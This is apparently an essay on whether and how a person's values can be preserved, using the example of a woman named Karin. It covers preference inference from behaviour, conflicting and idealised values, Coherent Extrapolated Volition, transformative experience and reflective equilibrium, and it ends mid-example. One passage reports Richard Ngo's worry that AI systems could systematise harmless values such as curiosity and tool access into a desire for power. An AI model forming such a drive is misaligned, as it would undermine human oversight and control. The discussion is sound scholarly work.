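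Some philosophers reply that one career is better but the person does not know enough to tell which. Others appeal to vagueness and say there may be no fact about which career is better, just as there is no fact about whether some men with thinning hair are bald. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but holds that they can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

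These replies make less difference than one might expect to someone who has to act on Karin's values. If the vagueness theorists or Chang are right, there is no complete and determinate ranking for a doctor to discover. If the first reply is right, there is one, but Karin does not know it and so cannot tell the doctor.

### What behaviour can reveal

An observer who sets aside Karin's own account of her goals cannot determine them from her behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

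They distinguish a person's policy, reward function and planner. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation. The reward function, R, represents the person's goals by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns those goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A planner and reward function fit the person if applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, written p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help.

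Part of Karin's policy is to call her mother on Sundays. At least three explanations fit this and everything else she does.

| Explanation | Score for what Karin does | Score for anything else | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | picks the highest score |
| She always fails at the opposite goals | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest score |
| She has no goals | 0 | 0 | does what Karin does, whatever the scores |

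In the first explanation, she wants to call her mother. In the second, she wants above all to avoid calling her, but fails every Sunday. In the third, she calls without wanting anything.

A more believable account has the same weakness. Suppose it describes Karin as a loving daughter who is sometimes forgetful. If we reverse every score in her reward function, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of the goals it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour, but it describes Karin as a woman who hates her mother and is very bad at acting on that hatred.

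Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

1. Any explanation that fits will produce the policy after one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each explanation in the table consists of the policy plus a few short instructions. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
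3. A believable account must also specify how strong each of Karin's biases is in each situation. The policy does not contain this information, so the account is probably longer.
4. The reversed version of a believable account needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

Choosing the simplest explanation therefore tends to favour the absurd ones, and simplicity cannot be used to tell a believable account from its opposite. The third step is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with evidence that cultures, and individuals within one culture, disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

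Other definitions of simplicity do not seem to help. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* show that the problem remains, with some adjustments, if simplicity depends on a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but it should still allow others that spread the same trick across both.

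An observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. One common assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This rules out the second and third explanations in the table, but it treats errors as random when many are systematic. If Karin turns off her alarm every Sunday, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that she does not want to see her parents. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who instead infer people's goals together with particular biases, including the steep discounting that Ainslie describes. But calling the discounting a bias is itself a normative assumption, and so is trusting what Karin says about her values, because speech is also behaviour that the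 observer has to interpret.

Examining how a person reaches a decision could also help identify what they value. In one of the appendices, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only to four tens. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want money and call because her cards suggest she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to like her and call because his confidence suggests she will probably lose, as she hopes. To tell which reasoning led to the call, an observer must know what each step in it represents, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

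The theorem supports the sceptic less than it seems to. It would apply equally to someone with a single, consistent set of values, so it is no evidence that people have several. It also concerns what an observer can infer, not which values exist. A person could preserve Karin's whole policy without explaining it, and would then do exactly what she would have done, including sleeping through the visit. Only someone who wants to do what she was *trying* to do has to separate her goals from her mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people constantly make such judgments about one another and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Karin's daughter would rely on those assumptions if she acted for her mother.

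### Partial preferences and a cycle

Armstrong then looked for the raw material of values in how people picture situations. He defines a partial preference as a comparison that a person makes within one such mental picture. For instance, someone who thinks "that was embarrassing" ranks what happened below a version in which it did not happen, without ranking anything else. He suggests identifying a person's partial preferences by briefly describing a hypothetical situation and noting their immediate reaction.

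Some hypotheticals produce more than one partial preference. Suppose that during the fire at Notre-Dame, ten firefighters could have saved a relic, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Someone who answers at once that no object is worth a life expresses one partial preference. Someone who considers the relic's history, the feelings of believers and the fact that firefighters accept risks combines many. The second person also has preferences about how to reason, such as a distrust of arguments that merely favour the status quo.

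Partial preferences can contradict each other without the person noticing, because each comes from imagining a different situation. Suppose Karin at 25 has a free Saturday and could visit her parents, show a client round a building, help her brother move house, or go swimming. When she imagines her father's disappointment, she would rather visit her parents than see the client. When she thinks of the commission, she would rather see the client than help her brother, who could hire a van. When she imagines her brother carrying boxes alone, she would rather help him than visit her parents, who can wait a week. These three preferences contradict each other because they form a cycle. She has not compared swimming with any of the other options.

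If she acted on each preference as it came to mind, she could keep switching plans forever. She would start with the client, pay a little to switch to her parents, a little more to switch to her brother, and more again to switch back to the client. She would then have her original plan and less money.

Armstrong wants to combine partial preferences into a single utility function, which gives every option a number. In one of his methods, each preference sets a target gap between its two options, equal to the preference's weight. He then chooses the numbers that come closest to these gaps by minimising the squared errors, with errors on weightier preferences counting more. If "parents over client" and "client over brother" have weight 2 and "brother over parents" has weight 1, the parents get 1.5, the client 0.75 and the brother 0. Here are the results of that weighting and some alternatives.

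| What to do with the cycle | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Give all three preferences equal weight | parents, client and brother tie |
| Give "brother over parents" half the weight of the others | parents, client, brother |
| Give "parents over client" half the weight of the others | client, brother, parents |
| Drop "client over brother" | brother, parents, client |
| Leave a gap | no order among the three |

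Any of the three can come first, depending on a rule that Karin never chose. Swimming involves a gap in her preferences rather than a contradiction. Armstrong's method gives unconnected groups of options the same average score, so swimming gets 0.75 in the worked example and ties with the client. The tie results from this convention for handling missing comparisons, so it isn't evidence of how much Karin likes to swim.

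Armstrong would let Karin's preferences about her own preferences influence the rule. She might think, for example, that family should count double. This helps only if those preferences agree, and he recognises that they may not, since one person can want a simple morality and also want to keep the full complexity of what they care about. He accepts that people construct the result from Karin's preferences and that it was not in her head beforehand, so a sceptic can fairly say that preserving it means preserving something new.

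### From conflict to "nothing to preserve"

However, the sceptic's conclusion is much stronger than this and does not follow. Karin can write her three preferences on three lines of paper, and a daughter who keeps the paper has an exact record of the unresolved conflict. Leaving swimming unranked is just as easy, because an incomplete ordering is a list of the comparisons that hold. If Karin has one bundle for work and another for home, there are two bundles to preserve.

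Conflicting values are easier to record than to act on. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concedes that an AI system could represent several incommensurable values by keeping every option that no other option beats on one value without doing worse on another. But to act, the system must select one option, and Spizzirri argues that it will then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. The daughter with her sheet of paper would also have to choose in one of these ways.

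The same is true of Karin, who had to choose how to spend her Saturday. If she had no settled way of choosing between her parents and her client, then a daughter who also has none has not lost any of her mother's values, though she may lack her mother's judgment. Queloz argues that when values conflict, the person who acts must decide which matters more in this case, and nobody else can decide for them. An adviser who knew every consideration that had ever mattered to Karin could tell her what they favoured, but she would still have to decide whether to do it. If her daughter acts in her place, the daughter has to make that decision herself. So the conflict can remain after Karin is no longer able to decide, even though her own way of settling it may not.

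An incomplete ordering offers some guidance, because it excludes every option that is worse than another available one. The Stanford entry describes a theory of choice that justifies choosing any of the remaining options. The objection is that a series of such choices can leave a person worse off. Someone might give up music for law, then law for a slightly worse career in music than her first, without ever choosing an option worse than the one she gave up. The philosopher John Broome replies that the first choice counts against the second, so she should keep to the first unless she is prepared to disown it. If Broome is right, anyone preserving Karin's incomplete ordering should also record her past choices and which of them she stood by.

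### Making values systematic

People also try to reduce the conflicts among their values. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how someone can come to see earlier values as examples of a simpler, broader one. A child's wish to win games may become an adult's desire for large achievements, much as Karin's wish to beat the girl in the next lane grew into ambition. In Ngo's clearest example, utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

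People who follow several moral rules may have no way to decide what to do when two of them clash, and replacing the rules with one simpler value gives them an answer. But the simpler value no longer matches everything they cared about, and Ngo thinks most people reject utilitarianism because they are less willing than utilitarians to accept that loss. He calls this reluctance conservatism. He also notes that people feel the urge to systematise mainly in morality and rarely in matters such as taste in food. Values can also change in the opposite direction and become more specific, as when someone who valued friendship in general comes to care mostly about a few particular friends. Ngo worries that AI systems might combine fairly harmless values, such as curiosity and gaining access to tools, into a desire for power.

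Queloz doubts that there is an underlying system. Facts about geography fit together. If two statements about the positions of Paris and Prague conflict, at least one is wrong, and a person can often work out a missing fact from the others. Pluralists such as Berlin and Williams think that truths about values need not fit together in this way. Honesty may require Karin to tell her mother that her husband is dead, and kindness may require her not to, without either requirement being a mistake. Queloz also argues that people inherited their values from many traditions, which mixed haphazardly, so anyone who believes that the result is harmonious should explain how it became so.

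The argument for this view is convincing, but it depends on value pluralism. A utilitarian would say that the apparent conflicts can all be reduced to differences in welfare. Schwartz's value circle shows some order in people's priorities, but it also predicts that their values will conflict.

Removing contradictions from a record of values can distort it, even when the person doing so means well. Queloz cites researchers who extracted moral requirements from a language model and then filtered them for consistency. If the requirements really conflict, he argues, the filter removes part of what the researchers set out to record. Elsewhere, Queloz describes a dispute in which Ronald Dworkin tried to define liberty and equality so that they could not conflict, while Williams doubted that anyone could or should do this.

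The same could happen to Karin's honesty. Suppose a helpful relative defines honesty as telling the truth to people who can bear to hear it. By that definition, her evening answer to her mother, "later", is honest, and the conflict disappears. But Karin also loses her reason to feel uneasy about the answer, or to look for one that is both kind and true.

Some values may be lost if they are traded off against others. Raz imagines someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting, and Raz thinks that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of valuing a companion as these people do. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, such as those of marriage. Even so, anyone who tried to make Karin's values consistent by setting an exchange rate between money and her visits to her mother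 would be attributing to her an attitude she does not have.

Karin's values did not become more consistent as they developed. When she came to think that silence can deceive, her idea of honesty became more precise and began to conflict with her kindness in situations where it had not before.

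## The view that idealised values are what should be preserved

Some philosophers would say that Karin's honesty and kindness conflict only because she has not finished thinking. They think the contradictions in what she wants now are mostly surface errors caused by missing facts, hasty reasoning and feelings she would rather not have. They would preserve her idealised values, which would be free of such errors, and use her partial preferences only to work those values out.

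### From informed desires to ideal advisers

The researcher Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 trace the idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered whether a man's future good is whatever he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to him.

In 1979, Richard Brandt turned this into something like a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, and finds out which desires survive. Suppose Karin hates asking for help because classmates once laughed at her for it. If the reluctance fades once she clearly pictures how her friends actually respond, Brandt would call it irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that a procedure for undoing accidental childhood associations separates healthy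 desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection has some force. Karin's loyalty to her brother also dates from childhood, and if enough vivid reflection wore it away, that would hardly prove it was a mistake.

What a fully informed person would desire can also be a poor guide to what their actual self should do. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and have no wish to look. In 1986, Peter Railton addressed this problem by asking what the informed version would advise. On his account, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory. It is one of the full-information theories, which define what is good for people by what they would want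 if they knew everything relevant.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more practical aim, which was to find a goal for a very powerful AI system that would not depend on its programmers' own moral opinions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the system work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough to use, whereas a definition of a person's good has to give the right answer in every case. Anyone acting for Karin also needs a method, so some objections to Brandt and Railton will matter less to her daughter than to a philosopher.

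### How the idealisation works

The first step is to add facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, although he would deny it.

The second is to remove errors of reasoning. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought they would see a much simpler way and prefer it.

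Next, the person reflects on what they are like. For example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people, but he is rationalising his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he wishes, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder among the things Fred wants on reflection. Yudkowsky also imagines people developing together, since nobody forms their values alone.

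The last step is to check for agreement, for which Yudkowsky uses three measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from a result they would agree with as soon as they heard the explanation to one they would find incomprehensible.

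Agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's very distant idealised selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp, that is a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. If the results were too chaotic, the system should stop rather than guess.

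While he was still finishing the essay, he decided that the rules on weighing agreement might not belong in the starting procedure. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the basic restriction that the system would act only on what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might not agree about pizza toppings.

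The same check can apply to one person. Karin could reflect in many ways, and a cautious daughter would rely on the conclusions that most of them lead to.

### Why people trust their corrected views

People often correct themselves and rarely feel they have lost anything by it. Bernard Williams described someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because they think it is gin, when it is actually petrol. Taking the glass away does not override that person's values.

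*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) explains why a desire corrected by accurate information deserves more respect than the original. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not available. A desire based on an accurate idea of an option is for the option as it really is, and Sobel thinks such desires are what people ordinarily mean by what they "really want".

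Sobel was answering David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should bother to idealise them. Cleaning a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be right and cleaning it would be pointless. Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. Careful testers vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates between them, so that each person gets an accurate impression of every flavour. The testers need no prior view about which flavour is best.

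This is a good but limited reply, and it explains why adding facts seems so harmless. People also tend to treat the corrected view as what they meant all along. At 60, Karin might say that honesty had always ruled out her silences with buyers and that she had failed to see it. But if she had instead decided that buyers' misunderstandings were their own affair, she could have said just as sincerely that by honesty she had only ever meant not telling lies. She would have felt that she had meant it all along in either case, so that feeling is weak evidence that she held either view from the start.

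The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that idealisation gets much of its appeal from cases of simple mistakes about means, like the one about the petrol. But defenders also want idealisation to break cycles of preference, exclude cruel desires and settle conflicts between things a person values for their own sake. Carlsmith argues that if ordinary knowledge of the world cannot determine what someone should want for its own sake, perfect knowledge cannot either. Karin at 25 could know everything about the client and her father's birthday and still not know which matters more.

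### Can one adviser know every life?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach was unworkable, fifteen years before he defended idealisation against Enoch. The approach needs an ideal adviser who knows what each possible life would be like. According to Sobel, a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can spoil the ability to experience another. He later gave the example of a first kiss. An adviser who had experienced many possible first kisses could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

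Perhaps the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 report Sobel's four objections to this. Remembering a life alongside thousands of others is very different from living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it. The process might drive the adviser mad. After so much perfection, the adviser might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of their life after a severe brain injury. And since a person's outlook changes over time, there would be a different adviser for every moment, each with different advice.

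Connie Rosati made a related point in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article by contrasting ice cream with ways of life. Choosing liquorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn obliviousness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser able to appreciate both lives from the inside would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

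Rosati also doubted that people have reason to care what their adviser wants. The adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals for themselves are among their motivations. If Karin wants to become more attentive to others, the advice of a more attentive Karin connects with something she cares about, though this reply helps only with ideals she already has.

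Several changes would lower the demands on the adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, identifies the argument's crucial premise as the requirement that the adviser never err. An adviser who may sometimes be wrong does not have to live every life, and people make good judgments about lives they have not led. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Muehlhauser and crazy88 prefer a parliament, in which versions of Karin who had developed along different paths would vote and trade with one another, so no single version would have to take in every life.

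The parliament deals with the forgetting and remembering, because each member lives only one life. It also gives the conflicting advisers a way to reach a decision. But no member can compare all the lives, and the result depends on which members are chosen. If most of Karin's possible paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a mad majority. The parliament also doesn't clearly help if its members decide that the real Karin would be better off dead.

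These replies seem to save the idea as a practical guide. Karin's daughter has only a handful of options, so she doesn't need an adviser who can rank every possible life. The replies help much less with a choice about what sort of person to be, where the members of the parliament would disagree for the reason Rosati gives.

### Many ideal selves

A 2022 article in *Synthese* extends the disagreement with the example of an environmentalist called Greenie. She wants health, friends, interesting work and, above all, to protect nature. With full information and perfect consistency, she might become a conservationist, a climate scientist or an investment banker who funds green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds her work interesting and enjoys the company of her comrades. Each of these people would be Greenie with her errors removed, yet the conservationist would be horrified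 by the terrorist, who would despise her for doing so little.

The article gives two objections to choosing the ideal self closest to the actual one. The first is that several may be equally close, depending on whether closeness means keeping the most present values, the strongest or the oldest. The second is that closeness deserves no special authority, since people idealise because they think their present selves are mistaken. The first objection is serious. The second is weaker when the aim is to preserve values, because someone who wants to preserve Greenie's present values has a reason to favour them, although a theory of what is good for her may give no reason to do so.

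The ideal selves could vote instead. Each would rank the options, and the one with the most points would win. The article accepts that some voting rule could probably produce an answer every time. But a real person could not work out the result, and she might not care about it, since the ideal selves could have voted for the winning option for contradictory reasons.

### The same facts in two orders

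Ideal selves can differ even if they have learned exactly the same things. Suppose Karin at 25 gives family and success equal weight, 50 points each. She is about to read her father's diary, which records the birthday she missed and the many evenings he hoped she would call. She is also about to learn exactly what it would be like to build her own firm and run it very well.

If she reads the diary first, she sees the firm's long hours as more evenings when he waits by the phone. If she learns about the firm first, the diary saddens her, but she accepts a parent's loneliness as a normal result of a child's independence.

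In a simple model of this, each piece of information moves the value it supports towards 100, covering a percentage of the remaining distance equal to that value's current points. A value at 50 points covers 50 per cent of the distance, and a value at 25 covers 25 per cent. The diary therefore raises family from 50 to 75 and lowers success to 25. Learning about the firm then raises success by a quarter of the remaining 75 points, to about 44, and family falls to about 56. The table shows the weight on family for each order, if Karin keeps going over the two things in the order she learned them.

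| | Diary first | Firm first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| After the first thing she learns | 75 | 25 |
| After both | 56 | 44 |
| After going over both a second time | 65 | 35 |
| After going over both a fifth time | 98 | 2 |

Both Karins know the same facts, and neither has made an error of logic, yet more reflection makes them disagree more. The order of review also affects the outcome. If the Karin who read the diary first always reviewed the two things in the opposite order afterwards, she would end up prioritising success.

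Unlike an ice-cream taster, who can rinse between flavours, Karin cannot put the diary out of her mind before she thinks about the firm. The order would make no difference if she could, or if each piece of information always moved her by the same number of points. If each moved her by 20, she would finish at 50, where she began. So the example proves only that full information need not settle a person's values. How often it fails to do so depends on how people take in what they learn. Carlsmith notes that ordinary life is full of such accidents, since a chance meeting can decide what someone reads, where they live and who their friends are.

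### Who chooses the idealisation?

A defender might say that one of these orders, or some mixture of them, is the right way to idealise Karin. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each.

One way to choose an idealisation procedure is to ignore the person's own attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but it doesn't settle conflicts between ends. A being that knew everything might also need a brain the size of a galaxy, and its advice could be unintelligible. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself insisting on a universe of tiny mirrored machines instead of a world of happy puppies, and able to explain the machines only by comparing them to happiness and abstract jazz. Other requirements, such as empathy or a calm mood, introduce value judgements, because the facts don't determine why a calm state is better than an agitated one.

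The procedure could instead follow Karin's present views about how to reflect. But these may conflict as much as her other values do, and may vary with the weather or what she had for breakfast. It is also unclear why her wish not to be ambitious should automatically override her ambition, since both are desires. And if her present views are the final standard for how to reflect, they can never be mistaken.

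The remaining possibility is to use the procedure that Karin would approve after idealisation. This is circular, and almost any procedure can pass the test. Suppose she learns that a novel containing no false statements would turn her into a contented egoist. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, just as a brainwashed person might say of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that choosing among idealisations is partly an act of self-creation. Karin's possible selves can advise her, but none has authority over her until she gives it. Even if every procedure led to the same self, she could reject it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealised self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, and Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self.

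If this is right, Karin has to create some of her idealised values by choosing, rather than discover them all, and her daughter cannot make those choices for her. The weak point in Carlsmith's position is that such a choice may look arbitrary if there is no standard for it to meet. He admits that he has no worked-out answer.

### How much the defenders can save

One reply is to idealise in small steps. Karin first gets a good night's sleep and a few missing facts, and the slightly wiser Karin then chooses the next improvement. At each stage, a recognisable version of her approves the next. This protects her from sudden transformations and from vastly more intelligent advisers, and it is probably how a sensible person would proceed. But the order of the steps still affects the result. In the example of the diary and the firm, Karin could approve every step on either path and still end up with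 opposite priorities depending on which path she took. Even an early, modest step can strengthen one side of an inner conflict and weaken the other.

A second reply is to keep only what the idealisations share. However Karin reflects, she will almost certainly not decide to torture cats or devote her life to eating bricks. Both idealised Karins probably still love their father and would never lie to a buyer. Carlsmith accepts that such agreement can show that some choices would be mistakes for her, even if her idealised selves disagree about much else. This preserves a good deal, and is especially useful to somebody who mainly needs to know what Karin would never have wanted. But it doesn't help with the client and the birthday, where she most needed help. What the idealisations share also depends on which ones count. If we allow the novel that produces egoists, her love for her father may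 no longer be shared, and we would need some basis for excluding the novel.

The *Synthese* article offers a third reply, which leaves the decision to the actual person. Karin should do what one ideal self would want, the one she would choose to become if she could survey them all. The article compares this choice to appointing a trustee. People already do something similar when they turn down a job because they dislike the person they would have to become to succeed in it. This reply can give a definite answer where the others don't, as long as there is a fact about which self Karin would choose. The article accepts that the problem returns if there is no such fact. Her choice might well depend on whether she had been thinking about her father or her firm that morning. And once dementia has taken away her ability to choose, her daughter can only guess which self she would have chosen.

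Yudkowsky himself advised that, in everyday life, a helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. By this rule, Karin's daughter may correct her mother's mistake about which box holds the diamond, but may not decide that her mother, on reflection, would have cared less about success.

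## The view that a way of revising values can be preserved

Karin's daughter may have no right to finish her mother's reflection for her, but she could still protect her mother's chance to do it herself. Protecting that chance appeals to people who think that a person's values never reach a final form that could be recorded, however much they learn. In their view, what lasts is the person's practice of revising those values.

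By 60, Karin has such a practice. When she is ashamed of a sale, she keeps thinking about it and tells her brother, who usually disagrees with her. She never settles the matter while she is angry. This is how she came to think that silence can deceive. On this view, preserving her values means making sure that any later changes to them happen in the same way.

### Why values stay unfinished

Ammann argues from the limits of the human mind.

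1. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of what the world might contain.
2. So people sometimes meet situations that they have never considered and have no attitude towards.
3. To cope with such a situation, they have to form an attitude.
4. An attitude to something genuinely new cannot already have been among their values, so forming it changes those values.

New technology often has this effect. Better contraception raised questions about sex, marriage and women's rights, and changed many people's attitudes to them. Artificial wombs, if anyone builds them, may do the same for parenthood, and Ammann thinks nobody can yet predict how.

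Someone who believes in fixed values could reply that these attitudes were latent all along. In the case of the child who hates violence, Ammann answered that early leanings can develop in more than one direction. A second answer, from the argument about new situations, is that a child born in 1500 would have needed some idea of an artificial womb to have a latent attitude to one. Ammann accepts that people sometimes discover a value they already held, but a believer in fixed values has to say this about every value anyone acquires.

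The fourth step is too strong, because existing values sometimes cover new situations. The first time a buyer sent Karin a text message, she already knew that she should not lie in her reply. Ammann's argument works better when an existing value gives no answer. Karin's honesty at seven gave no answer about keeping quiet, so she had to refine it. The argument requires only that this happen sometimes, and it clearly does.

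Another defence of fixed values is that only shallow values change. Ammann's example is Garry, who works at appreciating poetry until he loves it. Perhaps he valued pleasure throughout and merely found a new way to get it. Ammann replies that anyone can explain away any change of values by naming a deeper value that stayed the same, so the explanation rules nothing out. It also predicts nothing, because knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help anyone guess whether he will take up jazz. Ammann attributes some of the defence's appeal to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, which treats a change in someone's basic values as a misfortune or a failure of reason. People who accept the theory therefore have a motive to redescribe every sensible change of values as a change of strategy.

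All of this supports the claim that values change, but it doesn't yet show that anything constant guides the changes or that people make them for reasons. If new values happened to Karin the way grey hair did, she would have no practice of revising values to preserve.

### Reasons for values that a person does not yet hold

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires all recommend it, but they say that only a vampire can understand why. Paul calls this kind of change a transformative experience, which teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes what they care about most.

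Paul thinks that having a child is often like this. The usual way to make a big decision is to estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Before her daughter was born, Karin could not know what motherhood would be like for her, and she would have different priorities when she later judged the outcome. Paul (2015) argues in *Transformative Choice* that people cannot choose parenthood rationally if they base the choice on what they think it would be like for them. They can still choose it for what Paul calls revelation, that is, to find out what the new life is like and who they will become.

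Critics have tried to defend the ordinary method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa about a box that delights everybody who looks inside, although nobody can describe the experience. Looking seems rational. Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports are not choosing based on what the experience would be like for them, and that this matters when the choice will shape who they are. This is a fair reply for people who want to choose in that way, but everyone else can still trust the reports.

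The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Paul has misdescribed how people come to new values. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes two ways of changing oneself. In self-cultivation, a person changes to serve a value they already have. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because refusing their food conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. In aspiration, a person works towards a value they do not yet fully hold or understand. When Callard began a doctorate in classics, she could not have said exactly what was good about a classicist's life. She translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and the value of the work gradually became clear to her.

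Callard says aspirants act on proleptic reasons, which are provisional and based on a partial grasp of something good. She objects that Paul's reason, revelation, is too "promiscuous", because a wish to discover a new self supports emigrating just as well as having a child. *Choosing to be changed* adds that revelation leaves out moral reasons, and a prospective parent should surely think about the child. Callard also denies that people usually become parents in one leap. In Thomason's summary, from a review of *Aspiration*, future parents daydream about children, spend time with them and try to learn what raising them involves, so the moment of decision comes in the middle of a long process.

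Aspiration may not require the special kind of reason Callard proposes. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) describes learning to love running. At first he hated it but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. As he grew fitter, the misery faded and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. He had adequate reasons to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. This account seems right about running, and probably about much of what Callard calls aspiration. It also supports the view that a practice of revising values can be preserved, since it makes rational change in values ordinary.

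In Callard's account, aspirants depend on mentors because they have a weak understanding of what they are after, and this dependence makes preservation harder. Callard's best teacher used to listen closely and then reply, "Another sentence", and Callard would find that she had more to say. If Karin revises her values partly by arguing with her brother, her practice depends on him too, and she could lose it when he dies.

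### The standard model of revision

Most moral and political philosophers describe the revision of values as a search for reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant arguments and theories. A person starts with judgments they are fairly confident of, looks for principles that explain them, and revises one or the other wherever they conflict. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that a particular lie would not be, and who may have to give up either the principle or the judgment.

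Suppose Karin at 40 holds the principle that honesty means never saying anything false. She also judges that she wronged a buyer by letting him go on believing the roof was new. Her principle permits what she did, so she has to change something. She could dismiss her guilt as squeamishness, but she instead widens the principle to cover misleading silence. Under the new principle, some of her tact at family dinners, which she had thought harmless, is also wrong, so she has to adjust again.

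In the wide version of the method, she must also consider other principles she might adopt and the arguments for them. This makes it less likely that she will merely make her prejudices consistent, but it doesn't rule that out. A slave owner could bring his principles and judgments into perfect agreement. The method also doesn't determine whether to revise the principle or the judgment when they conflict, so two people who start from the same conflict can each follow it faithfully and reach different conclusions.

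*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model that separates equilibrium as a target from the process of adjustment. In the paper's computer simulations, mutual adjustment could improve a person's commitments. The separation matters here because only the process is a practice of revising values. Preserving the target would mean preserving a kind of idealised values, which raises the problem that different paths of reflection can produce different ideal selves.

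### When refining values pays

Revising values takes effort, but London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under certain conditions people should expect to do better if they refine their values before they choose. In one of their examples, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, to fight over it or to divide it. Then they consider how they could divide it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing it gives each of them what they most care about.

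The model represents refinement as splitting a coarse option into finer ones. For example, when Karin is 60, her mother asks when her husband will be home. Karin sees two options and scores each by how good it seems overall.

- Comfort her mother: 6
- Tell her that he is dead: 4

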